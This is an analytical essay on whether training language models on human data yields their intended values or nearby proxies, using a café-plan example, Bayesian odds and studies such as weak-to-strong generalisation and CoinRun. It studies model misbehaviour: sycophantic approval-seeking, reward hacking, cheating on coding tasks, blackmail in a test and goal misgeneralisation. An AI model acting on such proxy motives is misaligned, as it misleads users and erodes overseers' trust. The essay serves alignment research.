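# Does training on human data give AI systems human values, or only close substitutes for them?

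## How training shapes a model's goals

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get whatever goals they have from training, not from goals that developers write into them. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs score well. Most of the training data comes from people, as text they wrote or answers they preferred, so it is natural to expect the model to end up with human goals. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers want, disagree about whether training will produce these intended values or only something that resembles them.

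The best-known reason for pessimism, the small-target argument, is older than these models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) that the human species would fit into one tiny dot on a map of all possible minds. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he added that human values have many parts, and that losing a single part can ruin the result. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. If that is right, only a tiny fraction of possible goals are ones that people would be glad to see a very powerful system pursue, and a goal drawn at random would almost certainly not be one of them. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares this to a lottery, where not knowing which ticket you will draw is no reason to put your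 chance of winning at one half.

### Why training is not a random draw

Training, however, adjusts one particular network in many small steps rather than drawing a goal at random. Each step of this procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, is meant to lower the error on one batch of data. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that this is nothing like sampling evenly from all the networks that fit the training data, since nearly all of those would fail on new examples. They also object that the share of possible goals that are friendly depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting only two, that an event happens or that it doesn't, gives any event a 50% chance. MIRI uses its lottery example to attack the same fifty-fifty reasoning, but as a warning against easy optimism. Both have a point, so counting possible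 goals is no substitute for knowing which goals a training process favours.

What one needs instead is the goal prior: how likely each possible goal is to result from a given way of building and training a model, before taking the particular feedback into account. The feedback then shifts those probabilities. For two candidate goals A and B, the bookkeeping is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

P(A | feedback) / P(B | feedback) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(feedback | A) / P(feedback | B)]

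The first ratio on the right comes from the goal prior. The second compares how likely a model with each goal would have been to give the answers that earned high marks. Gradient descent does not literally compute these ratios, but they are the factors to examine. If A and B would have led to the same answers throughout training, the second ratio is 1, and the feedback does not change the prior odds between them.

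### What people put in at each stage

Leading developers publish little about how they train their models, so the most useful case is an open one. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and release the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training.

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled web sources, with a large collection of academic PDFs. Base training took about 47 of 56 days for the larger of the two Olmo 3 models. All sorts of people wrote the training text, and the prediction task does not favour a doctor over a scammer.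 Representing what is good for the patient helps the model predict the next line of a doctor's letter, just as representing what the victim wants to hear helps it predict the next line of a scam email.

That is why human goals already differ from intended goals at this stage. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* argues that a model that has only learned to simulate people should be about as well or as badly aligned as people are, and should share their selfishness.

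A pretrained model is also not yet an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) had Llama 3.1 405B, straight from pretraining, continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and then produced a series of stray facts of a kind common on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

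Those later stages are together called post-training. They usually begin with fine-tuning on example answers, in which the model learns to predict good replies to requests. The learning rule is almost the same as before, but the text is different. An appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives a range of thousands to millions of examples. The human information in them is somebody's idea of what a good reply looks like. Often that idea now reaches the model indirectly, through text written by another model. For instance, the examples for Olmo 3's reasoning model include synthetic ones with long chains of reasoning.

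Then come comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, to many such choices. In the standard version (the Bradley–Terry model) the scores r are set so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts an even chance that a rater will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. The record of a comparison is the same whether the rater picked answer A because it was correct, because it was longer, or because it agreed with her. The reward model has to infer the reason in order to score answers that no rater has seen. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A proxy here is something that usually accompanies the intended values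 in training but can differ from them.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This last stage needs no new human judgements. The reward model's scores only estimate human judgements, so if the model is optimised too hard for them, the scores can rise while the answers get worse. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. People choose the problems and define what counts as solving them, but these choices have very little to do with kindness or candour.

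Developers don't all run the training stages in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models stage by stage. Among them are Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before the preference stage, and a variant of Olmo 3 that goes from the base model to reinforcement learning with no example answers. Ettinger and colleagues also mix instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, so even the boundary between pretraining and post-training is no longer clear. Language models therefore have no single goal prior, because each training recipe produces its own.

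### Near human is not the same as on target

Two claims tend to travel together here. One is that training on human material gathers probability near human concepts. The other is that it gathers probability on the intended ones. It helps to write the second as a product:

P(intended goal) = P(human-like goal) × P(intended goal, given that it is human-like)

The chance that a model ends up with the intended goal is the chance that its goal is human-like multiplied by the chance that a human-like goal is the intended one. A human-like goal here is any goal built out of concepts that people use, such as winning, being admired or closing the sale. Training on human text raises the first factor, perhaps enormously, but may do little for the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the first factor rises from one in a trillion to 0.9. The product is then 0.45 if the second factor is 0.5, and 0.009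 if it is 0.01. Both are far better than a random draw, but 0.009 still leaves a chance of more than 99% that the model has some other goal.

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares discuss whether human training data tilts a model towards human concerns. Their answer, on the page *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, is "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with typos than the complete works of Shakespeare, but are still astronomically unlikely to do so. The comparison shows that a small chance can stay small after a large improvement, but not that the chance is small in this case. A monkey's keystrokes have no tendency towards English, whereas the dispute is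 over how strongly training tends towards the intended concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce a tangle of drives that bear only a loose relation to anything people have a word for.

### One request and four motives

Suppose a user has £30,000 in savings and a plan to open a café. Fixed costs will be £9,000 a month and each customer will bring in £3 after ingredients, so the café needs 3,000 customers a month, or about 100 a day, to break even. She mentions in passing in her plan that the rival across the street gets 60 a day. At that rate, the café would lose £3,600 a month and her savings would last a little over eight months. She hasn't done this calculation, and she is excited when she asks the model for its opinion.

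- If the model cared about the user's good, it would do the sum, put the result near the top, and suggest a cheap way to test demand before she signs a lease. She might not enjoy the answer.
- If it cared about the rater's approval, it would write for whoever marks the answer. For a rater who skims and likes warmth, that means praise and a soft word about competition; for an accountant, it means the sum. The savings matter only if the rater minds about them.
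- If it cared about looking helpful, it would produce something impressive, with strengths and weaknesses, marketing ideas and a launch checklist. The rival café might turn up as item seven of twelve. The missing sum would not show.
- If it cared about keeping the user talking, it would avoid any verdict that might end the conversation. It would admire the idea, ask what she plans to call the place, and offer to draft the menu.

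If the same user asks what 180 °C is in Fahrenheit, all four models answer 356, because the right number helps her, satisfies the rater, looks helpful and gives her a reason to come back. The same is usually true of fixing a bug or summarising a letter, and of most other requests. On these requests the four motives earn the same marks, so the last ratio in the odds equation is 1, and a million more such examples would not help distinguish the motives. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes the general point that training on outward behaviour leaves many degrees of freedom in a model's goal.

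Requests like the café plan do separate caring about the user's good from wanting the rater's approval, but raters' feedback doesn't always favour the first motive. If raters prefer the warm answer, their feedback penalises acting for the user's good in exactly the cases that could have told the motives apart. If the developers instruct raters to reward candour, and the raters check the arithmetic, the honest answer wins, but a model that only wants approval would give that answer too. Comparisons alone can't rule out a motive of pleasing the rater, because it fits whatever the raters prefer.

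### Knowing a value and having it

If asked what an honest adviser would tell the café owner, any of the four models would give the sum and the warning. All four have the same information about her interests, but each uses a different concept to choose its own reply. A con artist is a human parallel, since he often understands very well what is good for his victim. MIRI makes the same distinction when it notes that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. A model's good performance on moral questions is therefore weak evidence about its goals.

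A model's knowledge of human concepts may still affect which goals it is likely to acquire. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that a model can know what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean without being motivated by either. But he argues that because models learn such concepts so early, the concepts are more likely to shape their motives. A plausible mechanism is that training strengthens whatever in the network contributed to a highly rated answer, and can strengthen an existing concept more easily than it can build a new one.

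I think that argument works for the first factor but is incomplete for the second, because pretraining also supplies the neighbouring concepts. A model trained on human writing learns as much about flattery, salesmanship and telling examiners what they want to hear as it does about honest advice. Because it learns about all of these early, any of them could become a motive. Which ones do depends on how readily each comes into play during training and which answers are rewarded.

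Researchers disagree about what goals training produces. Some think that training on human material gives models the intended values, or close enough, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* cites models' good behaviour in situations they never met in training as direct evidence for this. Others, including MIRI, think that training produces proxies, which score well during training but diverge from the intended values as models grow more capable. Belrose and Pope think that training produces no exact inner goal, only learned patterns of behaviour that people afterwards describe in terms of goals.

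## The case that training lands on human values

People who expect training to produce the intended values, or something close enough, usually rely on three linked claims. First, a model that predicts human text well must already represent human values, so post-training only has to connect its behaviour to that representation. Second, training favours simple rules that work on new cases over the countless rules that merely fit the data. Third, values are easier to learn than skills, so a model that learns them early should keep them as it grows more capable.

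### Pointing to a concept the model already has

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known version of the first claim in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts with a perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do because of their values, so in one sense it would have learned those values. But nobody could pick out the part of the simulation that an AI should pursue. Pointing to human values requires specifying how the model represents them, which Wentworth calls the embedding.

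Real networks seem to make this easier. Networks trained only to predict their data often learn a concept of a tree that researchers can find, for example in one neuron or in one direction in the activity of a few neurons. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the details that affect things far away. Noise drowns out nearly all the others, such as the exact position of each molecule. Any system that has to predict a large world with limited computing power will save effort by using such summaries, so different systems should arrive at many of the same ones.

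On this account, a concept can be natural even if the thing it describes is messy. Human values are a jumble of habits that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but a tree is a jumble too. Wentworth compares a human's values to a tree's branching pattern, because good summaries of humans and trees would include each as one part. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple embedding of human values.

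If a model already has the concept its trainers mean, a little feedback could be enough to pick it out. One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* imagines a person who doesn't speak your language pointing at one power outlet and then another. You would assume she meant power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from. Suppose a model has 1,024 concepts that its trainers might mean, and each yes-or-no label rules out half of those remaining. Ten labels would be enough to identify the right one. A system that had to build the concept from nothing would need far more.

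Wentworth still put the chance of getting from a simple embedding to an aligned system at only 10–20%, which makes about 10% for the whole path, and perhaps half that in the long run. He later added that most readers had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees and other people rather than quantum fields. He is much less confident that the values themselves are, since they vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. In the café example, a model could have clear concepts of the owner, her savings and her excitement without a clear concept of how much weight a good adviser gives each.

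The answer also depends on what "human values" refers to. The reviewer who discussed power outlets considers what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, and admits to being unable to recognise that concept from ten examples. The ordinary meaning of the phrase is much easier to learn, and a language model surely has that concept, but ordinary usage is full of contradictions. If an AI maximised "human values" in the sense used in the average YouTube video, the reviewer would expect a lot of showing off and very little good.

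### Approval is a concept too

The larger difficulty is that any data about what people want is only a proxy for it. Wentworth hoped the data might be too crude for a model to learn the proxy exactly. Suppose the café owner's raters are tired and inconsistent, but favour good advice overall. A model might then do best by using its own concept of good advice to predict their ratings. But if it can detect that they skim and like warmth, it will do better by modelling the raters. The feedback therefore has to be accurate enough to point to the value while still being too crude to reveal how the developers collected it. Wentworth conceded that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

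His argument assumes the system would have to work out a model of the raters from the feedback. A language model already has much of this knowledge from pretraining, which teaches it about flattery as well as honest advice. There is also some direct evidence that proxies are easy to find inside models. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, describes work on "persona vectors", in which researchers compare a model's internal activity on examples with and without a trait. They can use the difference to turn the trait up or down. One such trait is sycophancy, which means praising or agreeing with users who need correcting. The difference doesn't capture everything the model knows about flattery, but it shows that there is a simple way to adjust it.

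This weakens the argument that training will land on human values because the model already has concepts of them that are easy to point to. A common way to express a preference for simplicity is to halve a goal's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose describing either good advice or rater approval from scratch takes 1,000 bits, and pointing to a concept the model already has takes 10. Pretraining then makes each goal 2^990 times more likely relative to a goal that gets no such help, but it doesn't change the odds between good advice and approval.

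The optimistic case depends on the value being simpler to specify than the proxy. It may be, because predicting what a rater will approve of may take a model of good advice plus a model of the rater's mistakes. If the mistakes took five extra bits to describe, good advice would start out 32 times likelier than approval to be what the system learns. But approval could instead be the simpler target, because it is easier to tell whether an answer sounds warm and confident than whether a café will fail. Even if good advice starts out likelier, that advantage lasts only until the ratings include enough cases where raters prefer the worse answer, since those cases favour approval.

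### Why networks learn to add

Pessimists can still argue that countless other goals would fit the same training data. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything. Their example comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, in which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add pairs of four-digit numbers.

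Belrose and Pope count 10,000 possible values for each number, which makes 100 million problems with 19,999 possible sums. A function here is any table that assigns one of those sums to every problem, correctly or not, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions. The training set of 992 problems fixes 992 entries in the table and leaves the rest open. The number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is therefore

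19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

A function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 training examples would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. Yet Belrose and Pope report that networks trained on these examples generalise to new problems. The amount of data still matters, as Caballero and colleagues found that performance starts to improve much more steeply at around 415 training problems. But 992 examples could never single out addition unless training already strongly favoured rules of that kind.

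Networks can learn bad rules. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing well on their training data and badly on a second set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% right on new examples, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. The poisoned networks' weights were often close to those of the good network, but ordinary training didn't produce them.

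One explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that rules which generalise well take up more of the space of possible weights. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, so even a random draw of weights would favour some behaviours over others. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found that poisoned networks occupied smaller regions than ordinary ones, as the hypothesis predicts. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the original training data noticeably shrank the region.

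Other experiments seemed to contradict this, because networks with randomly drawn weights that fit the training data generalised poorly. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that the conflicting experiments used different amounts of data. In tests on small networks with binary weights, they found that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. Either way, training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others.

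In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several critics reply that the parody counts functions when it should count programs or weight settings. Under that count, simple rules get a larger share, because a short description leaves spare bits that can take any value. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks learn to add, but the critics think it still predicts unwanted goals, since most goals a simple program could have are not the intended one.

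How much weight that deserves depends on whether the space one counts over resembles what training does. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, the chance that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until someone specifies how to choose the chord. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

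The essay still allows that counting goals gives some evidence. A commenter who defends counting puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at practically zero, but raises it to about 20% if the network grew out of a pretrained model and perhaps 50% after post-training. The commenter made these numbers up on the spot as an illustration, but nearly all of the change comes from assumptions about training, which the optimists say people should study.

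The addition example is good evidence against treating every goal that fits the data as equally likely, but much weaker evidence that training finds the intended goal. The training answers were all correct, and ordinary addition was a very simple rule that fitted them. If none of the 992 problems had a sum of 10,000 or more, ordinary addition would still fit, but so would a rule that drops the fifth digit, like a car's odometer rolling over. A network could avoid all the absurd tables and still learn the odometer's rule. Caring about the user's good and wanting the rater's approval are alternatives of this sort, because both are fairly simple and both fit most of the feedback.

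A few well-chosen examples can sometimes settle which rule a network learns. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an agent playing a video game was supposed to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge in training, and the agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin around in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. This is encouraging for the optimists, since the agent could have learned some strange rule that covered only the changed episodes. But the game's program can check whether the agent has reached the coin, while no program can check whether an answer served the café owner. If the developers ask a rater instead, they are back to measuring approval.

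### Whether values carry over to new situations

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that a model's good behaviour is likely to extend further into new situations than its skills. Many alignment researchers worry about the opposite, that a model's skills would carry over but its good behaviour would not, leaving it very good at pursuing an imperfect substitute for the intended goal.

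Millidge's main evidence is that predicting which answers people prefer seems to take so little beyond a language model. Reward models, which make these predictions, are often just a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a language model. A linear layer only computes weighted sums of the language model's internal numbers. If that is enough to predict people's preferences, the language model must already represent most of what the prediction needs. Millidge also thinks that language models judge whether a situation is ethical about as well as people do. He concludes that models learn values mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text, since people write about values so much.

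He adds that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it. A system that is unsure about values can also treat doubtful outcomes as bad and usually do fine, but there is no comparably easy fix for not knowing how to carry out a plan.

These arguments work best for outcomes that somebody has already described. Anyone can tell that it is bad for the café owner to lose her savings in eight months. But a rater sees only the model's answer, so he has to notice that it leaves out a calculation and then do the calculation himself. The small size of reward models doesn't settle the question either, because a linear layer fitted to ratings learns whatever best predicts them, and a layer that learned warmth could be just as small.

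Millidge himself separates judging well from acting on that judgement. He thinks AI systems are increasingly unlikely to fail to understand human values, but says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent. He also warns against optimising for a reward model's scores without restraint.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* objects more directly that the preference for simplicity helps skills to generalise more than it helps values. One plausible reason is that the world corrects mistakes about facts but not mistakes about goals. A model with a wrong idea of arithmetic will make errors in bookkeeping, physics and cookery, and training will penalise them all. A model whose goal is approval makes no such errors, because it can understand the world perfectly and still have the wrong goal. More capability would improve its understanding without giving it any reason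 to change that goal.

The most relevant recent experiment is OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a set of realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning, then compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, but without the material. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, bad advice and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

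Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour outside health, and training with no health or science conversations still improved scores on health tests. So the model had learned something broader than how to answer one kind of question, as we would expect if Millidge's argument is right. But most of the evidence is about how a model answers in tests that its developer chose and ran.

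It is harder to say which motive the training strengthened. A model would carry honesty from medicine into law if it cared about honesty, but also if it had learned that graders reward honesty everywhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that prompts telling models to take on harmful characters did less damage to the model with the trait training. This is slight evidence against a simple wish to please whoever is writing the prompt, but not against a wish to please the grader, who would mark down the harmful answer.

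The researchers also tried to undo the good behaviour by training models on bad medical advice. Behaviour worsened less in the model given the trait training, especially outside medicine. But the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come partly from reinforcement learning in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Arguing from how models behave

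The founders of the AI company Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, think ordinary use already provides the evidence. They wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025) that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch them plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of point by saying that friendly talk is weak evidence of friendly goals, since developers trained the models to talk that way. Barnett and his co-authors reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

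Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident as signs that models have "alien drives", including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts and extreme flattery. Barnett and his co-authors point out that people do all of these things. They say the incidents are rare and fit a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones.

A forum reply, *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, agrees that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. How much weight they deserve then depends largely on how much one trusts theory over observation. The reply's author is still optimistic that developers will solve alignment by building, testing and correcting successive systems, as Barnett and his co-authors also expect.

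The cookie example is a good argument against the idea that a friendly model is secretly planning a massacre, but a weaker one against the idea that the model wants approval. Plenty of people bring cookies to work because they want their colleagues to like them, and no one needs special evidence to take that possibility seriously. Similarly, if flattery and cheating are human drives, the list of incidents supports the claim that training on human material produces human-like goals, but it also shows that some of those goals are not the ones developers intended. A commenter on the essay adds that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, because a human who became superintelligent might well cause a disaster too.

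Barnett and his co-authors accept part of this. They say the most plausible future risks are the ones with precedents in existing systems, and give sycophancy and reward hacking as examples. They think developers can find and fix these problems in new versions, as they have with earlier faults. But people have to notice a fault before they can fix it, and sycophancy is harder to notice because the system is telling them what they want to hear.

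## The case that training lands on nearby proxies

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that training on human data makes a model more likely to care about human concepts, but their comparison with typing monkeys implies that the odds remain poor. Their reason, given in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, is that training might mix concepts such as "love", "friendship" and "kindness" into whatever drives it produces, and a drive that involves kindness in some way can still be very different from kindness. Even a model that cared about something people value would have to care about it in exactly the right way, which they consider a narrow target.

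On another page of the supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can learn to predict people without coming to resemble them. Their example is an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She can become very good at this and stay sober. Getting drunk would make her predictions worse, since she might confuse one drunk with another, so someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would learn not to make her drunk.

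The comparison with an actress works better for drunkenness than for values, because drunkenness interferes with predicting people, while caring about a café owner would not obviously interfere with advising her. An actress also has a character of her own before she learns a part, whereas a network starts with random weights and any character it has comes from training. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model has the feelings it can portray, but it doesn't show what the model has instead. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that it is something not very human. If so, the model's goals could be further from the intended ones than a wish for approval is.

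### Several reasons to paint a barn

On the page *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI trained to paint your barn red. It might do the job because it likes, for example, moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from you. They think a mixture of such preferences is most likely. In training the mixture produces a red barn, but it could produce something else in an AI that was smarter or had more control over its surroundings. They offer human evolution as a precedent.

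The example shows that several motives can produce the same behaviour in training, but it doesn't show that training will produce a wrong one. The trainers could vary the job. An AI that liked bright colours would do badly if they wanted the barn painted dull grey, and one that liked smooth strokes would do badly on rough stone.

A liking for approving looks is harder to catch, as was the wish for the rater's approval in the café example. It could be told apart from wanting a well-painted barn only on jobs where the owner likes a bad barn or dislikes a good one, and on those jobs the AI that wants to please scores higher.

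### Errors that follow a rule

Yudkowsky made this argument about human raters in *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In MIRI's later edition, he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, and a system that learns exactly what they reward learns a wrong description of what they want.

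A model can learn a rater's errors when they follow a pattern. If a rater picks the warmer answer whenever a user is excited about her own plan, a model that learns this habit will match his labels better than one that learns only which answer is actually better. When a tired rater sometimes clicks the wrong button, no rule predicts which comparisons he will get wrong, so a model does best to ignore those labels.

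For an illustration, take 1,000 comparisons and two hypotheses about what the labels record: which answer is good for the user, and which answer the rater approves of. The two agree on 980 comparisons. They differ on the other 20, which are cases like the café plan, and each time the rater's label follows approval. Suppose each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.95 to the label it predicts and 0.05 to the other one. The 980 shared predictions leave the odds unchanged, while each of the 20 multiplies the odds in favour of approval by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Altogether the evidence favours approval by

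19^20 ≈ 4 × 10^25

This rater gives the label that is good for the user 98% of the time. If he slipped at random in 5% of cases, we would expect about one of the 20 labels to be bad for the user, but all of them are.

The goal prior can't easily outweigh the labels. When approval took five more bits to describe than good advice, good advice started out 32 times likelier, but two labels are enough to overturn that because together they favor approval by a factor of 19², or 361. To stay ahead after all 20 labels, good advice would need a description about 85 bits shorter than approval's.

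The result changes if the model's idea of approval is also inaccurate. Suppose it mispredicts 20 other labels that "good for the user" predicts correctly. Each of those labels divides the odds favoring approval by 19, which cancels the earlier evidence and returns the odds to the prior. This is roughly the situation Wentworth hoped for in *Alignment By Default*, where the feedback is too crude to reward a model of the raters.

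But the balance lasts only until the model finds a more accurate account of the rater. For example, "good for the user, except that the rater prefers warmth when she is excited about her own plan" would get all 40 disputed labels right. If pointing to a concept the model already has takes 10 bits, an exception built from four such concepts takes about 40, and explaining the 20 extra labels saves 85. The exception saves more bits than it takes because a short description covers the rater's errors.

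A model could in principle represent what is good for the user separately from the rater's mistakes, and pursue only the former. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because it compares the model's output with the rater's labels, including the mistaken ones.

Yudkowsky expects similar trouble with any reward that people give. A high score can come from a good answer or from an answer that fools the person scoring it. He also thinks nobody knows how to use training to aim a system at facts about the world, such as whether a café survives, rather than at the data and rewards it receives.

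He also doesn't expect a model to end up pursuing exactly what its training rewards. In his view, a model that learned perfectly would pursue high ratings, while one that learned imperfectly would pursue something else that nobody chose. Imperfect learning is less hopeless than he makes it sound, because a model that fails to learn the raters' mistakes may end up with better judgement than the raters.

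### When the student copies fewer mistakes

Unlike this calculation, gradient descent doesn't weigh hypotheses against each other. It also runs for a limited time, so training could end after a model has learned the main pattern in the labels but before it has learned the exceptions.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested how far models copy the errors in their training labels. They had small language models label examples, then fine-tuned much stronger models on those labels, mistakes included. The stronger models were more accurate than the small ones in nearly every setting, which would not have happened if they had copied the labels perfectly.

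The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On 22 sets of language tasks, some of them about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied its labels. Larger students also agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although the researchers had trained them all to match its labels.

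A student can outperform its teacher because each has knowledge the other lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%. So the figure of 4 × 10^25 poorly predicts what a network will do after brief training. Networks can and do learn less from mistaken labels than an ideal reasoner would.

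The results were much worse when Burns and colleagues trained students to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to this report's question. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which would take the student in the example above from 60% to 62%.

Longer training can also undo the benefit. When students were much stronger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap on the preference task, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, plain fitting would end in perfect imitation of the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the supervisor must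 be reliable and that the student shouldn't train for too long on the supervisor's labels. So the more feedback developers use, the closer they may come to the Bayesian result.

The small models' mistakes were probably easier to avoid copying than human mistakes would be. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models may have had no ready concept of how a small model such as GPT-2 goes wrong, whereas future models will probably have clear concepts of human behaviour. Those future models might therefore easily learn to copy human errors, such as those a rater makes when tired.

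Developers can discourage the student from copying its supervisor. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But none of their methods worked in every setting, and this one relies on the student's first guess being better than the supervisor's. That is plausible for a question about grammar or common sense, but less certain when the question is how bluntly to tell an excited person that her business will fail.

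### The agent that ran past the coin

A model can learn a proxy even if every reward is correct. In what is called goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. It then does badly even by the measure its developers used in training, whereas a model that has learned to exploit raters' mistakes scores well while behaving badly.

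The standard example is the coin experiment from the dispute over counting arguments. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. Only reaching the coin earns a reward.

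Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 video game levels for 200 million time steps. Each level had a coin worth 10 points, always next to the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

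An agent that runs right will bump into some coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues had anticipated this problem and measured how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see.

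Agents trained with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels were much more likely to go for the coin in new levels, and moving it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level learned to fetch them from anywhere.

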